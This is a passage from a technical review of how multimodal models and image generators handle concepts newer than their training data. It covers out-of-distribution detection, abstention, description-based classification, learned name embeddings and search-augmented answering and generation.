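The 13.8% shows that the image embeddings contain enough information to separate most of these photos if someone supplies the right names. Supplying them is much harder for new concepts. The objects in this test are old, so the models had a chance to learn their names. A product launched last month isn't in WordNet, the language model's training data may not include it, and the text encoder may turn its name into a useless vector even if the operator types it in.

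### When the new name joins the list

All of these detectors count an input as OOD if it falls outside a given list of categories, so they don't test whether the model has learned the categories on the list. Lin and colleagues argue that category-based definitions of OOD are inadequate for open-vocabulary models because these models have no fixed set of categories.

Suppose a shop uses CLIP to identify phones and adds a new phone's name to its list. Accepting a photo of that phone used to count as a miss and now counts as a success, although CLIP's weights haven't changed. If the photo still matches the name of last year's phone slightly better, CLIP gives the older name, and the detector doesn't flag the photo because both names are on the list. The measured FPR95 may even improve, because a hard case is no longer in the unknown group.

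Adding a name also makes NegLabel slightly more likely to accept any given photo. The new label adds the same positive amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, so every photo's score goes up if the negative labels stay the same.

OODConceptBench provides some evidence that recognition can change a great deal while detection stays almost the same. With pet breeds as the known classes, Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.830 on the full set and 0.831 on the hard subset, and an FPR95 of 0.650 and 0.658. Recognition was four times lower on the hard subset for the CLIP model they used to select the hard images. Similar detection scores are expected because a detector that compares photos with pet breeds never uses the name of the concept in the photo.

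Luo and colleagues don't say which convention their FPR95 follows. If it is the usual one, their 65% means that 6.6% of alarms are right, as in the alarm example. Some authors treat unknown photos as the positives instead. The threshold would then catch 95 of the 100 new photos but raise 6,435 false alarms, and only 1.5% of alarms would be right. Like AUROC, FPR95 depends on the known classes. It was about 0.79 with STL-10 and 0.95 with CIFAR-100, and 0.95 is no better than rejecting photos at random.

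A simple precaution is to keep a list of names that are newer than the model. If a photo matches one of these names, or the name of a close predecessor, the system could send it to a person until a test on labelled photos shows that the model can tell the new concept from its predecessor.

### When known things change their look

A detector can also raise false alarms because a known thing looks different from before. Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026) designed *T-QPM* for this kind of drift. It takes a photo with a caption and makes four comparisons:

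- the photo with the names of the known classes
- the photo's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class in the current period
- the caption with the class names
- the caption's class probabilities with the same averages

T-QPM adds these up using two weights that it relearns in each period, while CLIP stays frozen. It sets the threshold once at the start. To keep that threshold usable, training penalises any change between periods in the share of known photos that pass it.

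The main test used CLEAR100, a set of photos of 100 classes from ten successive periods, with photos from the captioned dataset COCO as the unknowns. T-QPM's FPR95 rose from 17.4% in the second period to 20.5% in the eighth, while MCM's rose from 31.1% to 39.3%.

These figures may be unreliable. MCM's FPR95 on CLEAR100 rises by exactly 8.2 points between the two periods for all five sets of unknown photos, and switching to a weaker image encoder raises it by exactly 2.0 points in all 30 comparisons. Separate measurements would normally vary more. T-QPM's result for the second period is also inconsistent, at 17.4% in the main comparison but 10.3% in a test of its settings, although both used the same data and encoder.

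It also seems odd that the method subtracts the match between the caption and the class names, because an accurate caption such as "a red bus" then makes a photo of a bus look less familiar. Naiknaware and Sekeh's reason is that the caption of an unknown photo may overlap with known classes, but the same is true of most known photos.

Even if the results hold up, T-QPM solves only part of the problem. It needs captions and newly labelled photos in every period, and its label list never changes. It could help a system keep recognising cars as their designs change, but it cannot determine that a new class has appeared.

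### Getting a multimodal language model to abstain

A multimodal language model can answer "I don't know", so an operator can try to make it do so when a concept is unfamiliar. The easiest method is to ask for a confidence level with each answer, but all the models that Fu and colleagues tested on LiveVQA were overconfident. Other methods compare repeated answers, read the model's internal probabilities or train the model to decline to answer. A system can also use any of these signals to decide whether to search the web.

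In *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on LLaVA-1.5, using questions about unfamiliar entities. They used another model to remove unclear photos and questions that didn't require outside knowledge, so that most remaining errors would come from missing knowledge. They then sampled ten answers to each question and counted the answer as known if at least seven were correct.

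This procedure requires the correct answer, which a running system doesn't have. The system can only check whether the ten answers agree. Disagreement is a useful warning, but a model can also be consistently wrong, for example by giving last year's name for a new phone nine times out of ten.

Song and colleagues used these labels to train the model to decline unknown questions. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on the desired responses with methods that train on ranked pairs of responses. Each pair ranks the correct answer above "I don't know" for a known question, and "I don't know" above the model's own wrong answer for an unknown one. The test had 3,000 questions, of which 40% were unknown. The results below are for the 7B model trained with ORPO, one of the paired methods. In the "prompt" rows, the prompt also includes two examples and an instruction to admit ignorance.

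| Version | Correct answers, % of all questions | Unknown questions declined, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.8 | 5 |
| Original with prompt | 45.5 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned | 34.4 | 82 |
| Fine-tuned with prompt | 27.6 | 92 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 35 |
| ORPO with prompt | 40.0 | 66 |

The prompt is the obvious first step because it raised the share of declined questions from 5% to 31% with almost no loss of correct answers. Training raised the share further but usually reduced the number of correct answers. Fine-tuning made the model decline most unknown questions, but the model also lost a quarter of its correct answers. ORPO with the prompt is a reasonable compromise. The larger 13B model did better with this combination, declining 85% of unknown questions, though its correct answers fell from 49.6% to 42.7%.

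The paper's main measure partly hides this drawback because it adds correct answers and justified refusals. The fine-tuned 7B model without the prompt scores 67.1% but answers only 34.4% of questions correctly. The best version scores almost the same, 67.3%, but answers 42.8% correctly. An operator should look at correct answers and justified refusals separately, because wrong guesses are probably more acceptable from a shopping assistant than from a medical one.

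Song and colleagues also tested the trained models on blurred photos and medical images, where the share of refusals reached 94–96%. They counted every refusal there as correct, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. The science test is more informative because half of its questions were known. ORPO raised the share of unknown questions refused from 52% to 71%, while correct answers fell from 30.3% to 28.1% of all questions.

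To measure the internal signal, Song and colleagues made the model write "I don't know" after each question and measured how probable it found those words. Before ORPO training, the average log-probability was −0.88 for known questions and −0.80 for unknown ones. Afterward, it was −0.76 and −0.63. The gap grew only from 0.08 to 0.13, which doesn't prove their claim that the model has learned where its knowledge ends. Without the spread of the values, we also can't tell how often the signal would correctly identify a single question as known or unknown. Their second measure, perplexity, is the same average log-probability on a different scale, so it adds no new evidence.

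*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes another internal method, which uses the probabilities of the first word of the answer to predict whether the model should respond. The study is about questions that the picture can't answer, so the method may not work when the picture shows everything needed but the model lacks the name, as with a sharp photo of a new phone.

None of these results involve concepts newer than the model. Song and colleagues used rare entities, and LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. A model shown a rare bridge may have several weak guesses, which repeated answers or internal probabilities can reveal. A model shown a new phone may instead have one strong wrong guess, which these methods would probably miss. Operators should therefore test any abstention method on recent products with close predecessors before relying on it.

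### Watching the stream as a whole

A single rejected photo is weak evidence of a new concept, but many similar ones are much stronger. In the alarm example, the 495 false alarms would be spread over many familiar classes, while a popular new product could account for 20 of the 35 correct alarms by itself. An operator could look for such groups as follows:

1. Save the image embedding of each rejected photo.
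2. Group similar embeddings each day and match the groups with those from earlier days.
3. Count how many different users contributed to each group.
4. Show a few photos from any group that grows unusually fast to a person who can name the object.

Grouping images should work reasonably well even without the right names. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, CLIP's image embeddings separated newly released Pokémon about as well as old ones, though accuracy was only around 35% for both.

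Suppose a group normally receives photos from three users a day and one day receives them from 12. If the users act independently, the chance of at least 12 is about 1 in 14,000. An operator who tracks 500 groups would see such a false alarm about once a month, compared with 495 a day. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, since a news story can send many people to photograph the same old building, so the threshold should come from past data.

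The total number of rejected photos is a less sensitive signal. If photos of new concepts tripled from 100 to 300 a day, the total would rise only from 530 to 590, and it typically varies by about 22 a day by chance. It can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a new phone camera or a change of season. The operator can check for this by running the detector each month on a fresh sample of correctly labelled photos of known concepts. If the share it accepts has fallen from 95% to 90%, false alarms have doubled to 990 a day, and the threshold needs adjusting.

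The text of users' requests can reveal new concepts that their photos don't. A new phone may look like the old one, but people will type its name. The operator can compare the words and phrases in requests with a list from before the model's cutoff, such as an old copy of Wikipedia's page titles, and count how many users type each term that isn't on the list. A term that goes from no users to 50 in a week is probably a new product, person or event. This method also works for image generators, which don't produce a similarity score to compare with a threshold.

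Misspellings and private names will produce many unknown words, so the number of different users matters more than the number of unknown words. The method will miss an old word with a new meaning, such as X for Twitter, unless the operator also tracks sudden increases in the use of familiar words. It is also better at finding popular concepts than obscure ones, because a concept mentioned only once will never show a rising trend. Most entities in the image requests that Wang and colleagues collected appeared only once.

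## Teaching a new concept by description, example or a learned name

Retraining is rarely the first thing to try when a model gets a new concept wrong. Often the image encoder can already distinguish the concept from others, but the model hasn't linked it to its name. A few words or pictures may supply that link without changing the model's main weights.

### Describing what it looks like

The cheapest method needs no pictures. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, gave CLIP a list of visible features for each class instead of only its name. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which features help to distinguish a given thing in a photo. For a hen, these might include a beak and feathers. CLIP compares the photo with each feature, and the score of class *c* for photo *x* is the average

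$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

where *D(c)* is the list of features and *φ(d,x)* is the similarity between feature *d* and the photo. Because of the averaging, a feature that is out of view lowers the score but doesn't rule out the class.

Take the photo of the Pokémon Quaquaval that CLIP labelled "peacock" with 99% probability. Suppose the operator replaces both names with features:

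| Label | Features | Similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaquaval | A cartoon drawing; stands upright on two legs; blue feathers | 0.29, 0.26, 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Peacock | A long train with eye-shaped spots; a small crown of feathers; a blue neck | 0.21, 0.24, 0.27 | 0.24 |

At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, Quaquaval now gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

Menon and Vondrick tested the method on two things that became famous after CLIP's release: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. They added a few photos of each to 50,000 ImageNet photos and looked at the ten best matches. The descriptions found every added photo. With the names alone, CLIP found none of the Wordle photos and returned keyboards instead. It found 10% of the *Ever Given* photos, a single picture in which the ship's name was readable. (The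 paper says there were five photos of each, but its results imply ten of the ship.)

This is encouraging, but the test covered only two concepts, both easy to describe, and included no similar ones that could be mistaken for them. A photo of one of the *Ever Given*'s sister ships, for example, would match the same description about as well.

### What the descriptions contribute

Menon and Vondrick also reported better accuracy on familiar classes, including a gain of 4.5 points on ImageNet for one CLIP model. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, measured a gain of only about 1 point for the same model when they used the standard template "A photo of a …" throughout. They then kept the class names but replaced GPT-3's features with random words and strings such as "jmhj, !J#m". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.3% with names alone and 58.6% with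 either GPT-3's features or the random text. Averaging over several versions of the prompt seems to help regardless of what the extra words mean.

Random text can't describe Wordle, so this result doesn't rule out descriptions for new concepts. But it does mean that gains on familiar classes are poor evidence for them. A more relevant test is to take the names away. Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024), in *Real Classification by Description*, did this on six datasets. These are their results for a large CLIP model, in per cent:

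| Dataset | Name only | Name and short features | Short features only | Full sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 65.6 | 70.1 | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| Cats and dogs | 87.9 | 93.4 | 17.1 | 49.0 |
| Car models | 72.1 | 72.9 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Birds | 62.6 | 63.7 | 3.6 | 19.8 |
| Flowers | 72.3 | 75.8 | 5.6 | 24.4 |
| Food | 78.7 | 84.7 | 40.4 | 65.0 |

The text encoder has no useful vector for a new name, so the last two columns are a better guide to performance on new concepts. Full sentences worked much better than short features, but accuracy on car models was still only 12%.

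One reason is that CLIP is poor at matching details to words. When Baron and colleagues asked it to choose the colour, shape or size of part of a bird from six options, it was right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images got 72% of colours and 81% of shapes right. A written description is therefore likely to help a multimodal language model more than it helps CLIP.

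Later methods still depend on class names. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) prompts a language model for short visual phrases but still attaches each one to the class name. If only the new class is described, its score may also not be comparable with the scores of named classes, so it is safer to describe the closest rivals in the same way, as in the Quaquaval example.

The language model that writes the description also needs information about the concept, either from training data that includes it or from a text supplied to the model, such as a launch announcement. Without either, it may describe something else with the same name. When asked about the scooter class "Vespa", GPT-3 listed the features of a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. If no text exists, photos can replace it. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes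 a procedure in which one model describes ten photos of a class and another combines the descriptions. The first model doesn't have to recognise what is in the photos, but the method requires ten of them for each class.

Descriptions are also easy to edit, which helps when the appearance of a known thing changes. Menon and Vondrick found that the features GPT-3 listed for a wedding included a groom in a tuxedo. After they added other clothing, such as a kimono, CLIP recognised weddings from more cultures.

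Teaching a concept by description doesn't change the model's weights, but the description can match photos that belong to other labels. For the phrase "lion, which has tawny or golden fur", two of CLIP's ten best matches were Chow Chow dogs. The method will probably fail on a new phone that differs from its predecessor only in a small detail, or on a person whose face is hard to describe. It can't help when a symbol's meaning has changed but its appearance hasn't.

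### Showing an example in the prompt

The prompt to a multimodal language model can include a labelled photo of the new concept, followed by a question about another photo. This requires no training and can be done with a single labelled photo.

In June 2026, Tür and colleagues tested how well this works on five models, using their set of 90 concepts. Thirty are ordinary things with made-up names, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Thirty combine familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and thirty resemble nothing that exists. The images also show each object with its colour, texture, background, shape or parts altered, at up to 20 increasing levels.

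The naming test gave each model the original object with its made-up name, four similar-looking photos with ordinary captions, and an altered version of the object with a blank to fill in. All five models used the made-up names least for ordinary things and most for objects that didn't resemble anything known. GPT-4o Mini in particular kept using the ordinary names.

This suggests that models can learn a name for a product that looks new more easily than a new name for a familiar thing. The test may overstate the difficulty with familiar things, because the prompt asked what the picture was "best described by", and "chair" is a reasonable answer even if the chair has been given another name. However, when Tür and colleagues measured the probabilities directly, the three open models also gave consistently low probabilities to the made-up names for ordinary things.

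The models also applied new names too widely. Tür and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of pictures and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether both could have the same made-up name. They collected 2,400 judgments on 800 pairs and gave the models the same task. People and models mostly agreed on which kinds of change mattered, and changes to shape and parts mattered most. But when parts were removed or the shape was deformed, the average human rating had fallen below 3 by the tenth level of change, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6.

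This seems to come partly from a tendency to agree with the question. When Tür and colleagues gave one of the models, Qwen2-VL, 1,000 pairs of completely different objects, it answered 6 ("agree") in 30% of cases. If an operator tests this method only on photos of the new product, a model that would give the same name to almost anything could get an excellent score, so the test also needs photos of similar products.

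### Adding examples of what it is not

The closed models in that study, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested newer models in November 2026 and added negative examples, which are pictures of things that do not have the new name.

Negative examples help because one photo leaves open which of its features matter. Ogata and colleagues treat a concept as a set of features that must all be present. If *V(I)* is the set of features in image *I*, the possible definitions after one positive example *I*⁺ and several negative examples *I*⁻ are

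$$\mathcal{H} = \{\,h \subseteq V(I^+),\ h \neq \emptyset : h \nsubseteq V(I^-_j) \text{ for every } j\,\}$$

Suppose a photo shows a new phone that is blue and has flat edges and three cameras. The phone could be defined by any one of these features or any combination of them, which gives seven possible definitions. Adding last year's phone as a negative example, also blue with flat edges but with two cameras, rules out "blue", "flat edges" and the combination of the two. The four remaining definitions all include the three cameras. The model still can't tell whether a red version counts, so a second positive example, showing the new phone in red, would also help.

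For a realistic test, Ogata and colleagues used 297 species that biologists had formally described since 2025. Each model saw one photo of the new species and three of other species, then had to say whether further photos showed the new one. The other species came from the same genus in the hardest version and only from the same phylum in the easiest. Scores are the average of the accuracy on photos of the new species and the accuracy on photos of other species, so guessing gives 50%:

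| Model | Genus | Family | Order | Class | Phylum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 75.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.2 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.4 | 79.1 | 84.6 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| CLIP, comparing images only | 65.4 | 65.2 | 68.6 | 87.5 | 74.0 |

Current models can learn a new species from one photo if the alternatives look quite different, but they make many mistakes when the alternatives are close relatives. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, did almost as well as the commercial models. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, since four photos don't always show what makes a species distinct. More negative examples generally helped, especially with close relatives.

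Saying which features matter also helps. In a separate test on generated animals, the models did better when the prompt explained that a single shape, texture or pattern defined the concept. GPT-6.1 Terra's score rose from 71.4% to 88.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 74.8% to 90.4%. For a new phone, a sensible prompt would include a photo of it, a photo of its predecessor and a sentence about the cameras.

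Example pictures in the prompt do no lasting damage because they don't change the model. But every request has to include them, which becomes impractical with hundreds of new concepts unless the system can look up the relevant pictures.

### Training only the new name

With a contrastive model, the operator can store what the photos show in a new word. Chen and colleagues call their version few-shot name learning. It works as follows:

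1. Add a new word for the concept, even if its name consists of familiar words, so that the embeddings of those words stay unchanged. The new embedding starts from one supplied by BERT, an older language model.
2. Put the new word into the captions of a few photos, for example "a woman in a cheongsam".
3. Make more captions by borrowing the wording from similar concepts. "People are dressed in a cheongsam" is acceptable, but "This animal is a cheongsam" is not.
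4. Calculate CLIP's usual contrastive loss and use it to adjust only the new embedding. Both encoders stay frozen.

On LAION-Beyond, Chen and colleagues compared this with methods that train something else. CoOp trains the words around the name, which all classes share, and CoCoOp also adjusts them to each photo. CLIP-Adapter trains a small layer that changes the image embeddings. Each method had four photos per absent concept. The results are averages over nine domains, in per cent:

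| Method | Absent concepts | Present concepts | Both lists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.7 | 53.4 | 24.7 |
| CoOp | 58.3 | 38.2 | 40.8 |
| CoCoOp | 27.8 | 40.9 | 23.9 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 68.7 | 46.7 | 53.2 |
| Few-shot name learning | 77.7 | 53.4 | 60.7 |

They argue that prompt tuning (used in CoOp and CoCoOp) and adapters can't replace name learning, because these methods don't change the new name's embedding. If that embedding starts out almost identical to a known name's, changing the surrounding words or the image embeddings can do little to separate the two labels.

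Real names often start out better than that, and CLIP-Adapter reached 68.7%, so other methods can also recover much of the lost accuracy. In four of the nine domains, a plain linear classifier on the image embeddings did about as well as name learning without using names, though it can only choose among the classes it was trained on. A stronger argument for name learning is that it lost no accuracy on familiar concepts, while CoOp lost 15 points and CLIP-Adapter lost 7.

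That last result follows from the design, since a list of old names doesn't use the new embeddings. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) reports the same advantage for an earlier method, with 74.2% on classes outside the training set against 64.1% for CoOp. However, a working system has old and new names on the same list, so it can give a photo of an old concept a new name, or the reverse. If about two-thirds of the test photos show absent concepts, separate lists would give name learning about 70% overall. The combined list gave 60.7%, so mixing the names lowered the result by roughly 9 points.

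### How many photos, and of what?

*Seeing Before Naming* (Adineera and Kim, 2026) reports results for one to 16 photos per concept. Its four-photo figures for few-shot name learning match those Chen and colleagues give for the combined list, so they probably come from that harder test. Accuracy on landmarks rose from 70.0% with one photo to 92.5% with four and 95.4% with 16. For insects and spiders, it rose only from 31.4% to 39.7% and then 43.7%.

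The difference probably comes from the image encoder. Landmarks look distinctive, while many insects differ in details that the encoder doesn't represent well, and a better name can't restore information missing from the image embedding. Adineera and Kim acknowledge that their method, SynerNet, which also adjusts the name's embedding to the photos at hand, has this limit. With 16 photos, SynerNet improved on few-shot name learning by only 1.9 points on average, and it has several more parts to train and maintain, so few-shot name learning is probably enough for most operators.

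### When the photos have no labels

Sometimes the operator has a list of new names and a set of photos, but nobody has matched them. Chen and colleagues handle this case with zero-shot name learning. They group the photos, using labelled photos of familiar concepts to learn how fine the groups should be. They then average the image embeddings in each group and compare each average with every name on the list. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The photos that fit their groups best then serve as training examples for the matched names.

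The one-to-one rule can correct mistakes. Suppose there are two groups of photos and two new names:

| | Quaquaval | Chien-Pao |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Group B | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Groups A and B each match "Quaquaval" best. Assigning that name to A and "Chien-Pao" to B produces a total of 0.42. Swapping the names produces 0.46, so the algorithm selects that matching.

With 16 unlabelled photos per concept, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 62.7% on absent Pokémon, from 25.7% to 43.9% on landmarks and from 8.9% to 29.4% on food. It barely changed on folk art. The Pokémon result is surprising because Pokémon names are mostly invented words. But the untrained names must contain some information, since the starting accuracy of 15.5% is far above the 1% expected from guessing among 89 names. Averaging over a group of photos makes that weak signal easier to use.

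If this method matches photos to the wrong name, training makes that name fit them more closely, a risk that labelled photos avoid. The list of names also has to be right, because photos whose name is missing will be matched to another. A person should therefore check a few photos from each group before the new names are used, and it may be just as easy to label four of them.

### Damage to similar concepts

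Adding a learned name for one concept can make a model worse at recognising similar concepts. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) show this in *LiteEmbed* with two Indian sweets, anarsa and malapua. CLIP at first recognised none of the anarsa photos. After they trained a new embedding to be as similar as possible to a few example photos, CLIP recognised all the anarsa. They then trained a name for malapua in the same way, and accuracy on anarsa fell to 30%. Both embeddings had captured the same golden-brown, round appearance.

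Training even one name this way could make CLIP mislabel other dishes. Across the 80 dishes tested, this kind of training raised the average similarity between photos and the names of the dishes they show from 0.28 to 0.65. Suppose a malapua photo has a similarity of 0.55 to the trained name "anarsa" and 0.28 to the untrained name "malapua". CLIP will label it anarsa. The perfect score on anarsa photos doesn't measure this error, because it includes no photos of other dishes.

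LiteEmbed reduces the problem by adding two terms to the training loss. One keeps the new name close to broad categories such as "Indian sweet", and the other pushes it away from lookalikes. A language model suggests the lookalikes, and CLIP keeps those most similar to the photos. To apply the two terms separately, Agarwal and colleagues split the text embeddings into directions that mainly distinguish broad categories and those that mainly distinguish members of the same category.

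On the 80 dishes, training for similarity alone raised accuracy from 39.1% to 45.3%. With both extra terms, accuracy reached 69.1%, although the average similarity was only 0.39. Similarity to the right photos is therefore not a good measure of success, because the name must also have a low similarity to the wrong photos.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested concepts that emerged or became prominent after 2023, using four photos of each. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 68.9% on game characters, from 35.6% to 74.3% on landmarks and from 7.6% to 45.4% on fashion outfits. A language model chose these classes, so some may be older than intended. The paper doesn't compare LiteEmbed with few-shot name learning, and the two could well perform similarly.

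It does test the even simpler option of averaging the image embeddings of four photos and using the result in place of the name. This needs no training, but it raised average accuracy by only about 4 points and lowered accuracy on three of the seven datasets.

For a new phone, the operator should add last year's version to the list of lookalikes by hand, since the language model may not associate the two. It is worth retesting the most similar old concepts after adding any learned name. A learned name won't help if the image encoder can't distinguish the new concept from the old one, or if an old picture has acquired a new meaning and both labels now fit it.

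### New words for image generators

The same idea became popular for image generators under the name textual inversion, which Gal and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (2023). The user supplies about three to five photos, and training finds an embedding *v* for a placeholder word that makes the frozen generator good at removing noise from those photos:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2$$

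This is the generator's ordinary training loss, where *c(v)* is the encoded caption containing the new word. Training updates only *v*. The user can then put the placeholder in a prompt to request, for example, an image of the new mascot on a beach.

DreamBooth, by Ruiz and colleagues (2023), uses a similar number of photos but trains the generator's own weights. It links the subject to a rare word followed by a general one, as in "a [rare word] dog". It can usually reproduce the subject more faithfully than a single embedding, which can hold little detail, but it can also change what the generator draws for other dogs. To limit this, DreamBooth also trains on the original generator's pictures of ordinary dogs.

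A name learned for generating images isn't necessarily good for recognition. Agarwal and colleagues used textual-inversion embeddings as class names for the Indian dishes. With eight to ten dishes, these improved CLIP's accuracy by 15 to 22 points over the ordinary names. Beyond about 13 dishes they did worse, and with all 80 they scored 34.9%, compared with 44.2% for the ordinary names. The image-generation loss trains an embedding to reproduce its own subject, but not to distinguish it from others. A company that needs both recognition and generation should therefore train and test a separate embedding for each.

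Textual inversion can also make a subject hard to place in new scenes. Agarwal and colleagues added LiteEmbed's two extra terms to its loss. In their sample pictures, the generator then followed prompts more closely, such as one for a particular cat wearing sunglasses, but they did not measure the improvement.

Many current generators accept reference images with the prompt, so a user can often get a similar result without training anything. This is usually the better choice for a subject needed for only one request, while a trained word or a DreamBooth model makes more sense for a company that draws the same mascot every day. All three methods can copy the wrong details if the photos show an early prototype, and none can accurately draw the back of a product if the photos show only the front.

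## Looking the concept up: search and retrieval

Example pictures and descriptions help only if someone has them ready. A search agent, which is a language model that issues web or image searches, can find them when the request arrives and pass them to the model that answers the question or draws the picture. This second model can stay frozen, and nobody has to guess in advance which new concepts users will ask about.

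### Answering a question about a photo

Narayan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepMMSearch-R1*, give the example of a photo of a boat race. The user asks where the race is taking place, and Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal language model, can't answer. (It is Pacu Jalur, an annual race in Riau Province, Indonesia.) Their own model, DeepMMSearch-R1, handles such questions in steps:

1. Decide whether to search. If the model can identify what the photo shows and already has the facts, it answers directly.
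2. If it can't identify the thing, search by image. The model can submit the whole photo or describe the relevant part in words, and a second model then finds that part and crops it.
3. Read the results. The search engine returns similar pictures with their titles and the text around them, and another language model condenses the top five.
4. Search by text for any missing facts, using the name from step 3. If the results don't help, rewrite the query and try again.
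5. Answer the question.

Cropping helps because a search on a whole street scene may match the buildings instead of the scooter the user asked about.

Narayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to follow these steps. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro work through 200,000 existing questions about images with search tools. About 47,000 attempts ended in the right answer, and the smaller model learned to imitate 10,000 of them. Half of these needed a search and half didn't. In a second stage, the model made eight attempts at each question, and each attempt received a reward of

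$$R = 0.9\,s + 0.1\,s_{\text{fmt}}$$

where *s* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s*_fmt measures whether the model used the search commands properly. Training favours attempts that beat the average of their group. If two of the eight answers are correct and all eight attempts use the commands properly, the rewards are 1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.325. The model then becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the two successful attempts.

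Step 1 is the weak point for new concepts. The model searches by image only when it can't identify the thing in the photo. If it confidently mistakes a new phone for last year's, it will skip the image search and may look up the price of the wrong phone. The training questions came from a 2023 dataset, so the model got little practice at recognizing when something is newer than its training data. A simple precaution is to require an image search for product types that change every year, however confident the model is.

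### Text search and image search

LiveVQA, the set of questions about recent news, videos and papers, shows how much the kind of search matters. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 without search, with text search, and with MM-Search, a framework that can also search with the picture. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | No search | Text search | Multimodal search |
|---|---|---|---|
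| First level, news | 27.0 | 25.0 | 42.0 |
| First level, video | 22.0 | 21.4 | 33.0 |
| First level, papers | 0.4 | 0.6 | 36.1 |
| Second level, news | 5.2 | 3.6 | 27.2 |
| Second level, video | 7.2 | 5.6 | 15.2 |
| Second level, papers | 0.2 | 3.8 | 48.8 |

Text search needs a name, which the model lacks. The model can search for "flooded town with a stone bridge", but many pages fit that description. Irrelevant pages may also cause it to get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. This could be why Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on first-level news questions fell from 28.0% to 17.6% when it had text search.

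Image search supplies the concept's name, which the model can then use to find facts about it. That would explain why the model also improved so much on the second-level questions, which can't be answered from the picture alone.

Multimodal search helped GPT-4.1 most with the kinds of answer it had been worst at. Its accuracy on first-level news questions rose from 15% to 33% for events and from 6% to 36% for people, but only from 51% to 56% for organisations and from 39% to 43% for locations. The gain on people probably comes from captions, since the model can read a name next to a matching picture without recognising the face.

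Users may see smaller gains than these. Fu and colleagues kept only test questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a browser with reverse image search. The pictures also came from the web, so the search engine may often have found the same picture on the page that explained it. A user's own photo of a new phone has no copy online, so the search engine has to match it to other people's photos.

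GPT-4.1 failed on 58% of the first-level news questions even with multimodal search. Newer systems do much better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 94.0% with search tools in He and colleagues' test.

### A simple loop for image generators

An image generator needs more than a name. The agent has to find a picture of the right thing, and the generator has to accept it as a reference image along with the prompt. Son, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *World-to-Image*, describe a simple way to do this:

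1. The generator, OmniGen2, draws a first picture from the user's prompt.
2. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the picture with the prompt and works out what is wrong or missing.
3. It rewrites the prompt, fetches reference images from Google, or does both.
4. The generator draws a new picture, and the system scores it.

The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until the score is high enough or it reaches a limit, by default two rounds. It then returns the best picture so far. The score is a weighted sum,

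$$s = \alpha S + \beta K + \gamma A$$

where *S* measures how well the picture fits the prompt's meaning, *K* is the share of the prompt's key terms that appear in it, and *A* measures how attractive it looks. A term that is only partly present counts as half. If a picture shows two of three terms fully and the third partly, *K* is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

Son and colleagues tested the loop on 100 prompts, with 20 each on memes, news and events, pop culture, celebrities and niche concepts. The prompts either combine two unrelated concepts or mention people, things or events from after 2024. A language model graded how accurately each picture followed its prompt, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

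| Version | Accuracy to prompt |
|---|---|
| OmniGen2 alone | 75.5 |
| With prompt rewriting only | 76.4 |
| With image search only | 79.7 |
| With both | 86.8 |

The combination gained 11.3 points, more than twice the 5.1 points that the two parts gained separately. Son and colleagues explain that with image search alone, the generator can follow the reference picture too closely and neglect the rest of the prompt.

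These scores are hard to trust, however, because the grader has its own training cutoff and is given only the prompt and the generated picture, not a photo of the real thing. SDXL, a generator from 2023, scored 81.5 on the news and events prompts without any search, only 5 points below the full loop. Either those prompts required little recent knowledge or the grader failed to detect the mistakes. The loop also chooses its final picture partly by a language model's scores, which could favour pictures that such graders rate highly.

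Two of the agent's instructions would cause trouble with very new concepts. It must select at least one image from the search results, even if none is right. When a search finds nothing, it must replace unusual terms with common ones, for example "Dr Strange" with "Marvel superhero with cape". For a character announced yesterday, the agent could therefore give the generator a picture of somebody else as a reference.

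### Searching on every prompt

Wang and colleagues tested whether a generator benefits from search on every prompt. They compared no search with two search policies on SearchGen-Bench's familiar prompts and on those that need outside knowledge. Under the "blind" policy, a language model searched for every piece of information that might be missing. Under the "selective" policy, Gemini 3 Flash searched only where it expected an improvement. These are the scores out of 100:

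| Prompts | Generator | No search | Blind | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Qwen-Image-2 | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
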